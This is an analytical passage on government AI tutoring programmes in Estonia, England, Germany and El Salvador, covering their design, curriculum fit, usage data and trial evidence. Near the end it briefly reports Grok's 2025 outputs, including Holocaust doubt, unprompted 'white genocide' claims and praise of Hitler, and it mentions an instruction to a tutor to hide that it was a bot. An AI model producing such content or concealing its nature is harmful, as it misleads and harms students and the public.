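OpenAI decides how ChatGPT teaches in Study Mode, which families turn on when they choose. In Estonia, a public programme called AI Leap (TI-Hüpe) has written its own teaching instructions for ChatGPT. It offered this version to about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11, across nearly all the country's upper-secondary schools.

### Why the state acted

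Most students were already using AI. Ivo Visak, a former teacher and principal who heads the AI Leap foundation, cites Tallinn University research based on 2024 data. Plantera's *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer* reports that the research found about 90% of upper-secondary students used language models every month and about 85% every week.

Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes two worries behind the programme. One was that students who took finished answers from commercial tools would skip the work that builds their skills. The other was that good learners might use AI to get further ahead while weaker ones relied on it instead of thinking for themselves. In Sierra Leone, stronger students did gain the most, even from a tutor that rarely gave solutions.

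Estonia's government did not think it could ban tools that every student had on a phone. In the 1990s, its Tiger Leap programme brought computers and the internet into schools. This time students had the technology before their schools did, so AI Leap offered them a version designed for learning and trained their teachers. The ministry of education pays half of the first year's €4 million budget, and private companies pay the other half.

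The ministry also wanted a European chatbot, but Riin Saadjärv, its head of education technology, said the French company Mistral did not yet have a suitable product. The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* reports that the government made agreements with OpenAI and Google instead. The agreements bar the companies from training models on student data and require them to store it in agreed data centres.

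Students were supposed to get access on 1 September 2025, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025). But schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching. This was a serious obstacle because of the rules protecting minors' data. A change in the law in December 2025 removed the obstacle, and students got the application in late January 2026. Teachers had had ChatGPT and Gemini accounts since August 2025.

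### A new set of instructions

The students' application, called Iti, runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on Iti's behaviour. Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the foundation's development team keeps revising the system instructions in response to feedback. A planning slide by Visak (2025) lists a "master prompt" and a test plan. Iti therefore seems to be, like GPT Tutor in Turkey, a generalist assistant with teaching instructions rather than a specially trained tutor.

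In Apolitical's example, a student requests an essay on the Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes a polished one, whereas Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time.

Those questions are useful because a student with a week to write needs different help from one with an hour. Most of the tutors described so far have to infer how much time a student has. But if Iti gives more direct help to students who say they are in a hurry, students will soon learn to say so even when they aren't.

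Another example is less convincing. Foundation staff told an Irish parliamentary committee that when a student asks about the chemical properties of metals, Iti replies with questions such as "What do you already know about this topic?", according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. That helps a student who is revising, but a student new to the topic can't work out from questions alone that sodium reacts violently with water, and would be better off with a short explanation first. The students at Middlebury College, who gained from using plain ChatGPT, were also learning about an unfamiliar topic.

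### The 19 criteria

Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how Iti should behave. The team tests the application against them continuously and adjusts it where it falls short. Apolitical describes five of the criteria, and the table illustrates them with invented replies for the factoring exercise.

| What Iti should do | Possible reply about x² − 5x + 6 = 0 |
|---|---|
| Help the student plan | "What will you look for first?" |
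| Prompt the student to find their own mistakes | "Multiply your brackets out. Do you get the same equation?" |
| Ask the student to explain their reasoning | "Why do both numbers have to be negative?" |
| Reassure the student that confusion is part of learning | "Many people find the signs confusing at first." |
| Suggest ways to practise in a new setting | "Can you use this to find the sides of a garden?" |

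These criteria suit any subject by design. Visak told Plantera that Estonian education is "very knowledge-heavy", so the application focuses on how students plan, monitor and think about their own learning.

But none of the five depends on what the class has covered, so they do nothing to keep Iti within the syllabus.

Apolitical doesn't explain how the tests work, but tools that OpenAI built with the University of Tartu and Stanford University show one way to run them. Classifiers search chats, with names removed, for "learning moments", such as a student correcting an error. Automatic graders then score each moment on whether the student achieved their aim and whether the model followed good teaching principles. Other graders follow the same student over months. If the scores reveal a common failure, the team can rewrite the instructions and test again.

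Each change can cause problems elsewhere. Suppose Iti too rarely asks students to explain their reasoning, and the team adds a line telling it to ask more often. The score on that criterion should rise, but conversations will get longer and students may lose patience. The team therefore has to check the other 18 criteria.

### Local rules

Iti replies only in Estonian except in language lessons, and keeps its answers short to avoid overloading students. Only about a million people speak Estonian, so the state has a reason to want its schools' AI to use the language. Students complained that the language rule caused confusion when they were learning foreign languages. Iti has to recognise when a request belongs to a language lesson, which may not be obvious from a single sentence.

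Safety advice also has to be local. Visak told Thian that a model should refer an Estonian student to Estonian youth services and the emergency number 112, not the American 911. Even a homework application needs these referrals, because students treat AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal matters.

According to Visak, a recent law treats students' chats with AI as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the student's consent. This protects students who confide in Iti, but it also prevents teachers from routinely checking whether a student worked through a problem, or stepping in when Iti asks too many questions, as the supervisors in the Eedi trial did.

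### How much students used it

By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated their accounts, and just under half of them used Iti each week. Figures for May come from Visak (2026), in *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26*:

| | Students | Share | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to open an account | 19,674 | 100% | 75% |
| Opened an account | 12,417 | A little over 60% of those invited | 80% |
| Used Iti during the month | 5,705 | 46% of those with an account | 60% |

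Anyone who uses Iti every week also counts as a monthly user, so at most 46% of accounts were used weekly in May. More students had signed up since March, but the share of accounts in regular use had at best held steady.

Of all the students invited, 29% used Iti in May, which is much better than Maryland's 15% over a whole term. Apolitical writes that the programme isn't trying to raise use for its own sake and lets teachers and students decide how much to use Iti. The foundation still set three targets for use, and it missed two of them.

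### What students and teachers thought

Before the national launch, about 900 students at ten schools tried the application. Apolitical reports that they liked being asked questions instead of getting answers. But Saadjärv told The Innovator that students at first "didn't like it at all" because they were used to quick answers.

Later evidence is closer to Saadjärv's account. In the foundation's spring survey, students rated their overall satisfaction at 3.07, against a target of 4.2. About 47.5% were critics of Iti and 20% were enthusiasts, which gives a recommendation score of −27.5. The main complaint was that Iti asks too many questions. Other students preferred ordinary ChatGPT, although one praised Iti for being like an assistant teacher. Only 182 students answered, so the exact scores don't mean much.

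Helis Luks, an intern at the foundation, interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools. In *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, Luks reports that students thought Iti explained things well and made them think, but found some of its guiding questions too easy and noticed that it still made things up. Its refusal to give answers led some students to think and annoyed others. Use also varied between schools, mainly because some had done more to inform and interest students.

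The seven maths teachers Kivi (2026) interviewed for *TI-Hüppe programmi rakendumine gümnaasiumi matemaatikaõpetajate praktikas* were more negative. They said that few of their students used Iti and that many preferred freely available chatbots. One teacher had heard from students that Iti asked them questions when they wanted an answer. Another thought students gave up because Iti's questions never led them to what they needed.

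So some students kept using ordinary chatbots, though these interviews can't show how many. In Tennessee, it was hard to tell whether Khanmigo's refusal to give answers put students off. The Estonian evidence that this happens is stronger, because the students' own survey and their teachers both identify the questions as the problem. Questions that are too easy, or that don't help the student make progress, are a fault in the teaching, and better instructions could reduce them. That doesn't mean Iti should give answers on request, since a student who wants to finish quickly will object to almost any tutor.

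### Methods from outside the syllabus

Kivi's teachers also complained that AI tools solve problems with methods and notation that Estonian schools don't use. One had seen Claude, Anthropic's assistant, use L'Hôpital's rule, which the teacher thought should wait until university.

Suppose a student has to find the value that (x² − 5x + 6)/(x − 2) approaches as x approaches 2. Substituting x = 2 gives 0/0, which is undefined. At school, a student would factor the top into (x − 2)(x − 3), cancel x − 2, and get 2 − 3 = −1. L'Hôpital's rule instead divides the derivative of the top by the derivative of the bottom, which gives (2x − 5)/1, and this is also −1 when x = 2. The answer is right, but a student who copies it may be unable to explain why the method works, and hasn't practised factoring.

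The teachers were describing AI tools in general, so their comments aren't evidence that Iti does the same, though Iti runs on a generalist model that has learned both methods. For 2026/27, the foundation plans to fit the application to Estonian curricula and make its behaviour more flexible. Its staff told the Irish committee that they were working on adding Estonian teaching materials. So AI Leap started with the gap in method and is only now turning to the gap in content and order.

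More flexibility could address the complaint about too many questions, but Iti might then drift back towards ChatGPT's default behaviour. The foundation could use the 19 criteria to notice this, provided that some of them also penalise a tutor for withholding too much.

### Twelve risks and the foundation's reply

The foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to examine what could go wrong. Margit Sutrop, a professor of practical philosophy, and Katrin Laas-Mikko, a specialist in AI ethics, led the work. TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* sets out the 12 risks they identified:

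- Five concern education. The application may not serve the agreed aims of Estonian education. It may make assessment less honest and reliable, weaken the teacher's role, and add to teachers' workload. Schools may also lack the means to meet their legal duties.
- Three concern society. The application may fit poorly with the Estonian curriculum, language and culture. It may convey values that conflict with those of the state, or draw students away from other people.
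- Four concern technology and management. Data may leak, a supplier may raise its prices, or the service may fail. A home-built application may also be worse and less secure than one based on a foreign cloud service.

The first risk is the broadest, because Estonia's aims for education include general skills and the development of the whole person. An application could raise maths scores and still fail to meet those aims. The centre recommends judging Iti by them, including whether it supports deep learning and teachers' professionalism. The number of accounts opened is little evidence of whether Iti does so.

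The last risk makes the others harder to deal with, because building an Estonian application would reduce the country's exposure to foreign prices and values but might give students a worse tutor. The state has to decide how much quality it would give up for independence.

The foundation published its reply on 17 September 2026. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), the foundation was already working on several of the risks. Estonian education researchers had helped develop Iti's teaching principles, and teachers were getting training and materials for their subjects. The foundation was also testing, with the Estonian Language Institute, how well language models suit the country's language and culture. These measures address the risks to teaching and language, but none would prevent a price rise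 or keep lessons running if OpenAI's service failed.

### The trial

The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of Iti's effect on learning. They plan to combine standardised tests with students' chat records, and to track changes in motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month trial with roughly 20,000 students, while Visak's slides list more than 9,000. The smaller figure may be the number of students who agreed to take part.

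The researchers had published no results by early December 2026. Apolitical expected findings during the year, but according to Visak's slides, interim results are due in the 2026/27 school year and the full results the year after.

None of these accounts describes what the comparison group gets, which matters because the programme invited nearly every student in the two grades. The researchers could have delayed access for some schools, compared two versions of Iti, or encouraged only some students to use it, as Gallegos did in Chile, and each design would measure a different effect.

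Low use will also make any benefit hard to detect. If Iti improved its users' results by 0.2 SD, and only 29% of the students offered it were users, the average effect across all of them would be

0.29 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06 SD

That is about the size of the combined annual effect in Tennessee, which was not statistically significant. A trial with thousands of students might detect an effect of that size, depending on whether the researchers assigned individual students or whole schools.

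The chat records can't solve this problem, because students who don't use Iti don't have any. A fair comparison requires tests that both groups take. OpenAI, which supplies the model, also has an interest in the outcome, and it helped design the measurements. Having two universities involved should help, especially if they publish the full results, good or bad.

The programme is due to reach another 38,000 students in 2026/27, as new tenth-graders and vocational schools join. Teachers in basic schools, which cover grades 1 to 9, will also get training and AI tools, but Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that their pupils still can't use Iti. Visak acknowledges that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale. The foundation sensibly wants evidence of Iti's effects before offering it to younger children. Until then, those children are left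 with the commercial tools that worried the state.

### What Estonia controls and what OpenAI controls

AI Leap has more say over its tutor than a family using Study Mode, but OpenAI still controls the model underneath.

| | Estonia | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Writes the system instructions | Trains the model and sets rules that outrank those instructions |
| Testing | Sets the 19 criteria and tests models in Estonian | Runs its own tests before release |
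| Access | Decides which students get accounts | Keeps the service running |
| Changes | Can revise the instructions or look for another supplier | Develops and releases new models |

Under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, the foundation is a deployer. This doesn't hinder most teaching, but it matters more for safety and values. Visak described "pushing our partners" to adapt their rules for under-18s to Estonia, so the foundation evidently depends on the companies for some decisions in these areas. Laura Kalda, the foundation's chief operations officer, told the Irish committee, "We don't control the answers."

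The foundation also depends on OpenAI in a less obvious way, through model updates. OpenAI includes its latest models in ChatGPT Edu, so Iti should get better at maths and Estonian without any work by the foundation. But a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. If the foundation wrote a firm rule against giving answers because one model gave them too easily, a later model that follows instructions more strictly could withhold help from a student who needs it. The foundation would have to repeat its tests after each update, and the trial may measure the average effect of several models.

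Estonia would be more dependent on OpenAI if it had paid the company to train a special model. Because the instructions and the 19 criteria are texts, the foundation could take them to Google, or to Mistral once it has a suitable product, and the Language Institute's tests would help it choose. Saadjärv said the ministry was ready to negotiate with any European supplier that met its criteria. Switching suppliers would still require new contracts and months of testing, during which students would probably keep using whatever was on their phones.

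Some students prefer the free version of ChatGPT, which Estonia does not control. OpenAI supplies both that version and Iti, but only Iti follows the foundation's instructions.

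## Tying a general model to a syllabus: England's curriculum materials and product standards

England has started with curriculum content, whereas Estonia began with how its tutor should teach. England's government has collected curriculum documents for AI companies to build on, and it funds a lesson-planning assistant that works from a bank of finished lessons. Both projects rely on retrieving approved material.

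### How retrieval works

Suppose a school wants a tutor to teach quadratic equations from the maths department's own lessons. A typical system works like this:

1. The program divides each document into short passages, such as a worked example of factoring or a note on a common mistake with signs.
2. A person or a model tags each passage with its subject, year, unit and purpose, so that a hint and a full solution have different tags.
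3. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. It does the same with the pupil's question.
4. The program discards passages with the wrong tags, ranks the rest by how close their numbers are to the question's, and puts the best few in the tutor's input with an instruction to answer from them.

A common measure of closeness between a question q and a passage p is

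similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q · p is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. The question "How do I solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0?" is (3, 4), the lesson on factoring is (4, 3) and the lesson on the quadratic formula is (3, 5).

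Factoring: (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Quadratic formula: (9 + 20) / (5 × 5.83) ≈ 0.99

The formula lesson ranks highest because similarity depends on what a passage is about. Similarity doesn't take into account whether the class has reached the lesson, so only the tags can keep it out.

### Where retrieval fails

Good tags need up-to-date information about each class. England's national curriculum for secondary maths sets out what pupils should learn by the end of a key stage (a block of several years), but schools choose the order. So a "Year 9" tag could be right for one school and a term early for another.

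Even perfect tags control only what goes into the model, not what it learned in training. A teacher can add "use only factoring" to the system prompt, but someone has to change that rule when the class moves on to another method.

Gaps in the material cause a different problem. Suppose the pupil miscopies the equation as x² − 5x + 5 = 0. No two whole numbers multiply to 5 and add to −5, so the method in the lesson doesn't work. The best reply would be to ask the pupil to check the question. A model that falls back on its general knowledge might instead give x = (5 ± √5)/2, which is correct but doesn't help this class, while one restricted to its documents might offer nothing.

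Documents also go out of date. In *Tutor, Not Solver*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe PeteChat, a tutor for a university programming course. They had trained an open model on course materials, but found some outdated or wrong information about the course in 284 messages from autumn 2025. About 30% of the tutor's replies were generic. Their redesign called for retrieval from documents that staff keep up to date. Retrieval makes updates easier than training does, because a lecturer can replace an old handout in minutes but can't easily remove it from a model's weights.

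### The Department's test on Year 4 writing

The Department for Education's main evidence for supplying curriculum documents comes from marking rather than tutoring. In September 2023 it commissioned a project in which the company Faculty built a trial tool for Year 4 literacy (ages eight to nine). According to the technical report, *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024), a teacher pastes in a pupil's essay, and the tool highlights each error, gives a correction and shows the year group that the national curriculum links to that error. It then writes feedback and worksheets.

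Faculty turned the curriculum's requirements for spelling, punctuation and grammar into structured tables of errors. It then tested error detection on sentences and essays with artificial mistakes. When the government announced its curriculum store in August 2024, it reported an accuracy of 92% with the targeted content and 67% without it.

That is a large improvement, but the documents may not account for all of it. Faculty combined a rule-based language checker with GPT models and revised both in stages, so some of the gain could come from better engineering. Faculty also concluded that models do better with "highly structured requirements". A table showing which mistakes count in each year group helps more than a sentence about fronted adverbials in a curriculum document.

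The task was also easier to define than tutoring. A missing comma is an error whatever the pupil does next, but a tutor has to choose a method, and even a correct method may be one the class hasn't been taught.

According to the Department for Education's *Advanced Support Programme*, the Department has since opened a trial version of its store to the public, and five organisations are getting technical help with it from June to December 2026. The government's digital roadmap, *AI in education*, lists hackathons in June 2025 that tested how the store affected AI performance.

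### Aila, an assistant for teachers

Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes free lessons, built an assistant called Aila on the same principle. Oak designed Aila for teachers, and pupils see its output only in the slides, quizzes and worksheets their teachers decide to use.

A teacher starts with a subject, key stage or lesson title. Aila searches a bank drawn from Oak's roughly 10,000 lessons, and a separate model ranks the closest matches. The teacher can choose one as the basis for the new lesson. Aila then adds that lesson to the system prompt of a general model, which was GPT-4o when Oak described the system in December 2024. The general model drafts the lesson plan section by section, and the teacher can change each part.

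One section lists the prior knowledge pupils need, so a teacher can see at once if the plan assumes something the class hasn't covered yet.

A separate model checks each lesson for harmful content and can stop the lesson. But it has no information about the lesson's context, so it can't detect when a worksheet uses a method the class won't learn until next term. Oak also uses language models to grade samples of Aila's output against its teaching standards, and compares their grades with teachers' judgements. For any particular class, though, the teacher is the main check that material comes in the right order.

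Aila uses Oak's own material ["wherever possible"](Oak National Academy).

The general model has to supply more of the content when Oak hasn't covered the topic or the teacher doesn't pick an existing lesson.

The owner of a lesson bank also needs clear rights to everything in it. Publishers say that, without their permission, Oak developed its AI tool with copyrighted materials they had provided during the pandemic (Kenney, 2026, *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool*). Oak replies that the Publishers' Association hasn't identified any specific materials. If Oak had to remove lessons, Aila would have fewer to draw on and would have to generate more itself.

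### Time saved, and for how many lessons

The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) tested Aila in a randomised trial with 464 primary teachers in autumn 2025. NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* (2026) evaluates Aila's effect on teachers' workload. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in English schools, commissioned the trial and published the results in October 2026.

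Over ten weeks, teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, compared with 3.3 hours for teachers without it, a difference of about 49 minutes. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's resources to be no worse.

But the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* also reports that teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons, and less as the weeks went on. If every lesson took equally long to prepare, cutting the preparation of 7% of them to nothing would save 7%. For those lessons to account for the whole saving, they must normally take at least

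0.24 / 0.07 ≈ 3.4 times as long as the average lesson

That is possible, because Aila is meant for planning from scratch, which is slow. Teachers may also have reused its materials elsewhere. But they recorded their own time in diaries and knew which group they were in, so some of the difference may come from how they recorded their time. The teachers who used Aila most saved the most time, which suggests the effect is real, though they chose how much to use it.

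An earlier trial of ordinary ChatGPT makes a tempting comparison:

| | Aila | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Primary, all subjects | Lower secondary, science |
| Comparison group | Could use other AI tools | Planned without AI |
| Preparation time, relative to that group | 76% | 69% |
| Use over ten weeks | Declined | Declined |

The table doesn't show that ChatGPT saves more time than Aila. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that Aila's comparison group could use other AI tools, which would make any advantage from Aila look smaller. The Aila trial also didn't measure pupils' learning or how often plans strayed from the curriculum. Some teachers praised Aila's fit with the curriculum, but many preferred other AI tools.

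### RockStartIT: a pupil's tutor for one course

No teacher checks each reply from a tutor that talks to pupils, so the tutor's limits have to work without that check. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (Happe, Fuchß and colleagues, 2025) describes a small German example, the RockStartIT tutor. It runs on GPT-4o and helps pupils aged 14 to 16 with a single online course, in which they learn programming by studying the decline of bees.

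The researchers divided the course into files and put each piece of text under a heading such as task, hint, explanation, misconception or solution. In their example, the task is to write a function that checks whether a number is even. The hint mentions the modulo operator, which gives the remainder after division, and the solution is labelled "do not show". When a pupil asks for help with a task, the tutor should find the matching text and start with the hint. When a pupil asks about a concept, it should explain first and then offer an analogy.

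The system prompt instructs the model to use only this material and never to give the solutions directly. The model still has all its general knowledge, so it can still invent facts, and Happe and colleagues go too far when they write that the design eliminates these hallucinations. Keeping the solutions in the files is also a risk, as Khan Academy found with Khanmigo.

The headings describe what each passage is for, but not how far a pupil has got. Participants noticed this and asked for the tutor to follow the current chapter. So even a tutor that covers only one course can teach material in the wrong order.

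Thirteen people tried it for 30 to 45 minutes: six teachers or trainee teachers, and seven learners with an average age of 23.7. They found it easy to use, rating that 4.6 out of 5. The learners rated its usefulness at 3.43, with a standard deviation of 1.51. For seven people, that gives a 95% interval of roughly

3.43 ± 2.45 × 1.51 / √7 ≈ 3.4 ± 1.4

or from 2.0 to 4.8, which covers everything from disappointment to enthusiasm. A pilot this small can reveal faults, such as the missing link to the current chapter, and it shows that a small team can build such a tutor without training a model. It can't show whether fourteen-year-olds would learn from it. The researchers kept no usage logs either, so they couldn't count how often the tutor left the course material.

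### How to test for an untaught method

None of these English and German projects measured whether a tutor keeps to the methods a class has learned. Faculty's tool matched pupils' errors to year groups, which tests grade level, but it did this for marking rather than tutoring.

It wouldn't be hard to test this directly. Researchers could collect problems that pupils can solve by either a taught or an untaught method, have a simulated pupil get stuck, and count the conversations in which the tutor used something the class hadn't been taught. They could run the test with no information about the class, with retrieved lessons, and with retrieved lessons plus an explicit list of permitted methods. That would show whether retrieval adds anything to a plain instruction.

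The test would need a few hundred conversations, because a tutor that strayed in 2 out of 50 could have a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

### What England expects of AI products

The Department for Education has been more specific about method than about content. Its *Generative AI* (2025) sets out product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges, and a revision on 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

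Under the new standards, a product for learners should not provide final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. It should ask for the pupil's own attempt, start with hints or partial steps, and show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt". It should also report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do their thinking and how often it does so. Signs that pupils are handing over their thinking include pasting text into an answer box and clicking a button to reveal a solution.

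Switching from a coaching mode to one that gives answers more freely should take some extra effort or need a teacher's approval. ChatGPT's Study Mode would need to be harder to turn off to meet this standard in a school.

These are sensible rules for homework practice, but the rule on worked examples is too broad for a class's first lesson on a method. The Department allows exceptions in specific cases, but its only example is reviewing prior knowledge, when pupils are less likely to need a full worked example. Software would also struggle to recognise a "genuine" attempt, because a pupil who types "x = 1" may have tried for ten minutes or for one second.

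The section on manipulation covers both pupils and teachers. Products shouldn't flatter or deceive users, show unjustified confidence, use guilt or fear to motivate them, or pressure them by mentioning what their classmates have done. They also shouldn't prolong conversations to increase use. A related rule discourages persistent questioning without a clear teaching purpose, a reasonable caution for makers of Socratic tutors.

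Another rule is that developers should avoid giving products a personality or having them write "I think". Eedi's instruction to LearnLM to hide that it was a bot would conflict with these standards, though it predates them.

The Department describes its rules on cognitive development as a minimum that may change with the evidence. More evidence should come from a £2.5 million Education Endowment Foundation fund for research on how generative AI affects learning, including what happens when pupils hand their thinking over to AI.

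### Whether the standards bind

The standards are guidance, worded as "should" and "we expect". They refer to laws that bind companies, on matters such as data protection and online safety, but a tutor doesn't break the law by giving a pupil the answer. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspected that many tools already in schools wouldn't yet meet the new version.

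The government has moved slowly towards enforcement. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, reports in *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* that the government rejected amendments to a schools bill that would have set clear standards, and at the time promised only to "consider consulting" on certification.

By November 2026 the Department for Education was consulting on a certification scheme for educational technology. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the Department would run the scheme itself and could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) lists AI tutoring tools among the products the scheme would cover. Certification would help schools, which can't easily test a tutor themselves, but only if assessors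 hold long conversations with it. Many tutors withhold the answer at the first request, so a short test wouldn't show whether they give it later.

The standards apply to products for educational settings. A pupil at home with an ordinary chatbot account is largely outside their reach.

### The tutoring programme

In January 2026, the government announced a programme to develop AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils. Its invitation to companies, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, requires the tools to meet the safety standards, align with the national curriculum and be designed with teachers. The Department for Education then selected eight "Pioneers" to work with teachers and the government. It plans to share what they learn with other companies through its curriculum store.

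The requirement to align with the curriculum goes beyond what the standards say about pupils' thinking, but tools need to be tested against it. The government is developing national benchmarks with teachers, who write example classroom conversations and scoring criteria. It describes the benchmarks as checks that tools are accurate, age-appropriate and safe. A reply that uses the quadratic formula a term before pupils are taught it could pass all three checks, so the criteria would also need to cover which methods pupils have been taught.

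The programme has had some setbacks. In June, tutors worried that the tools would lack human oversight and called on the Department to consult them before rolling out the tools (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). Schools Week's *Education technology* page reported on 27 July that Google was no longer helping to develop them. In November, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported the view of the minister Paul Waugh. His view is compatible with the programme if he meant general chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the new tutors may well run on the same models, so schools will need to know which tools the government considers acceptable.

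Companies in the pilot will report on how their own tools affect pupils and teachers. Those reports will be weaker evidence than the Aila trial, in which an independent organisation compared teachers who had the tool with teachers who didn't. The Department for Education could arrange similar trials for the tutors, perhaps through its testing scheme, which it is expanding to more than 1,000 schools and colleges at a cost of £23 million (Department for Education, 2026).

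## Contested subjects: Grok in El Salvador and the claims of parents, states and children

England's standards for AI tutors mostly cover how much help a pupil should get. They give less guidance on what a tutor should say about religion, sex, national history and other subjects on which families disagree. El Salvador faces that question on a national scale, because its government has agreed to bring Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into its public schools.

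### What El Salvador agreed to

On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy Grok in more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years and reach over a million students. It promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and adjusts to each student's pace and level. Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo* reports that El Salvador and xAI would also set up rules for governance, auditing and safety. President Nayib Bukele described the country as a "testbed for innovation".

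Neither announcement explains how xAI would fit Grok to the curriculum. In November 2025 the education minister, Karla Trigueros, told legislators that the ministry would replace all its outdated study programmes. Teachers were still waiting for details, according to El Salvador Now's *Educators unions await details on curriculum overhaul* (2025). The planned change is a reason for xAI to use retrieval rather than train Grok on the old programmes.

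By September 2026, more than 1,000 schools had the government's digital programme, but it is hard to tell how much of the programme is Grok. It started with ten schools in 2024, well before the xAI deal, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists two developers besides xAI, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. In March, the World Bank (2026) approved a $501 million loan for teaching, devices and digital platforms in grades 2 to 11, and its announcement doesn't mention Grok.

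Musk has been less reserved. In August 2026 he wrote "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador" when he shared an interview in which the investor Jen Kha said that the schools had Grok for free (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*). A week later Bukele published the pilot's test scores.

### The pilot's scores

In June 2026, 1,198 students from 171 pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test for individual schools. Bukele said their results matched the German and Swedish averages of 2022, according to Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*. Three days after that article, the national results came out. The country as a whole scored 366 in reading, as El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) reports. Germany's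 reading average in 2022 was 480, so the pilot schools would have been ahead of the country by roughly

480 − 366 = 114 points

The OECD originally set the PISA scale so that 100 points equalled one standard deviation, so the gap is about 1.1 SD, more than four times the gain from Guided Learning in Sierra Leone. I don't think anyone should believe that a tutor did this in a year, and Bukele doesn't claim it did.

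The government had picked schools with good buildings, internet connections and communities that wanted the programme, and Bukele conceded that this creates a selection effect (Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026)). He also said the results couldn't be credited to the tutors alone, because the pilot included teacher training, infrastructure and other support (Carranza's *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (2026)). On average only seven students per school took the test, so the results depend heavily on who chose those students.

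The pilot had also been running for a little over a year by the time of the test, so it began months before the agreement with xAI, and Grok can have played a part in only some of it. The scores are almost worthless as evidence about Grok, though they may reflect well on the programme as a whole. Paz Zetino of the teachers' group Bases Magisteriales remains sceptical and argues that technology alone isn't solving the schools' problems (Diario Co Latino's *Bases Magisteriales* (2026)).

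### Grok's record

The objections to Grok in particular are mostly about what it has written on X, Musk's social network. NDTV's *El Salvador To Deploy Musk's Grok In Over 5,000 Public Schools* (2025) called it the "alleged 'Holocaust-denying'" chatbot. In May 2025, Grok expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust and brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July 2025, after xAI told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler. Around the start of 2026, people used its image tool to make sexualised pictures of real women and children.

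This record shows how quickly a supplier can change a model's treatment of history, though it doesn't predict what a Salvadoran ten-year-old will read, because a school version might not have the image tool or the same instructions. The episodes of May and July 2025 involved a few lines of instructions and no retraining. A ministry that lets the supplier edit those lines needs to test the tutor after every edit, as Estonia's foundation does with its own.

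The auditing rules promised in December could provide for this. But Enríquez (2026), in *La IA en la educación salvadoreña*, finds that official statements rarely describe how the government will evaluate the programme, and say little about data protection, opaque algorithms or dependence on private platforms. Enríquez studied the government's communication, not the tutor, so unannounced safeguards may exist. Since May 2025, xAI has published the system prompts of its public Grok. Publishing the school version's prompt as well would take almost no effort and would let teachers read it.

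The opposite worry is that Grok will do exactly what the government wants. Bukele's school reform bans "inclusive language", which in Spanish mostly means gender-neutral endings such as "todes". It also brought daily checks of haircuts and uniforms, which some unions see as the militarisation of education (Connor (2025), in *El Salvador schools enforce military-style haircut checks*). Telling a tutor to avoid certain word endings is easier than deciding what it should write when a student asks why the ministry banned them, or whether the mass arrests of suspected gang members violated anyone's rights. A ministry can slant a textbook on such matters too, but a journalist can buy the textbook and check it, which is much easier than checking a million private conversations.

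### A Catholic school system's assistant

Brisbane Catholic Education, which runs more than 140 schools in Queensland, Australia, took a more modest step. It gave staff Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot, and its own tool, Catholic CoPilot, which draws on Church teaching and helps teachers bring it into their lessons. As with Oak's Aila in England, the teacher decides what reaches the pupils.

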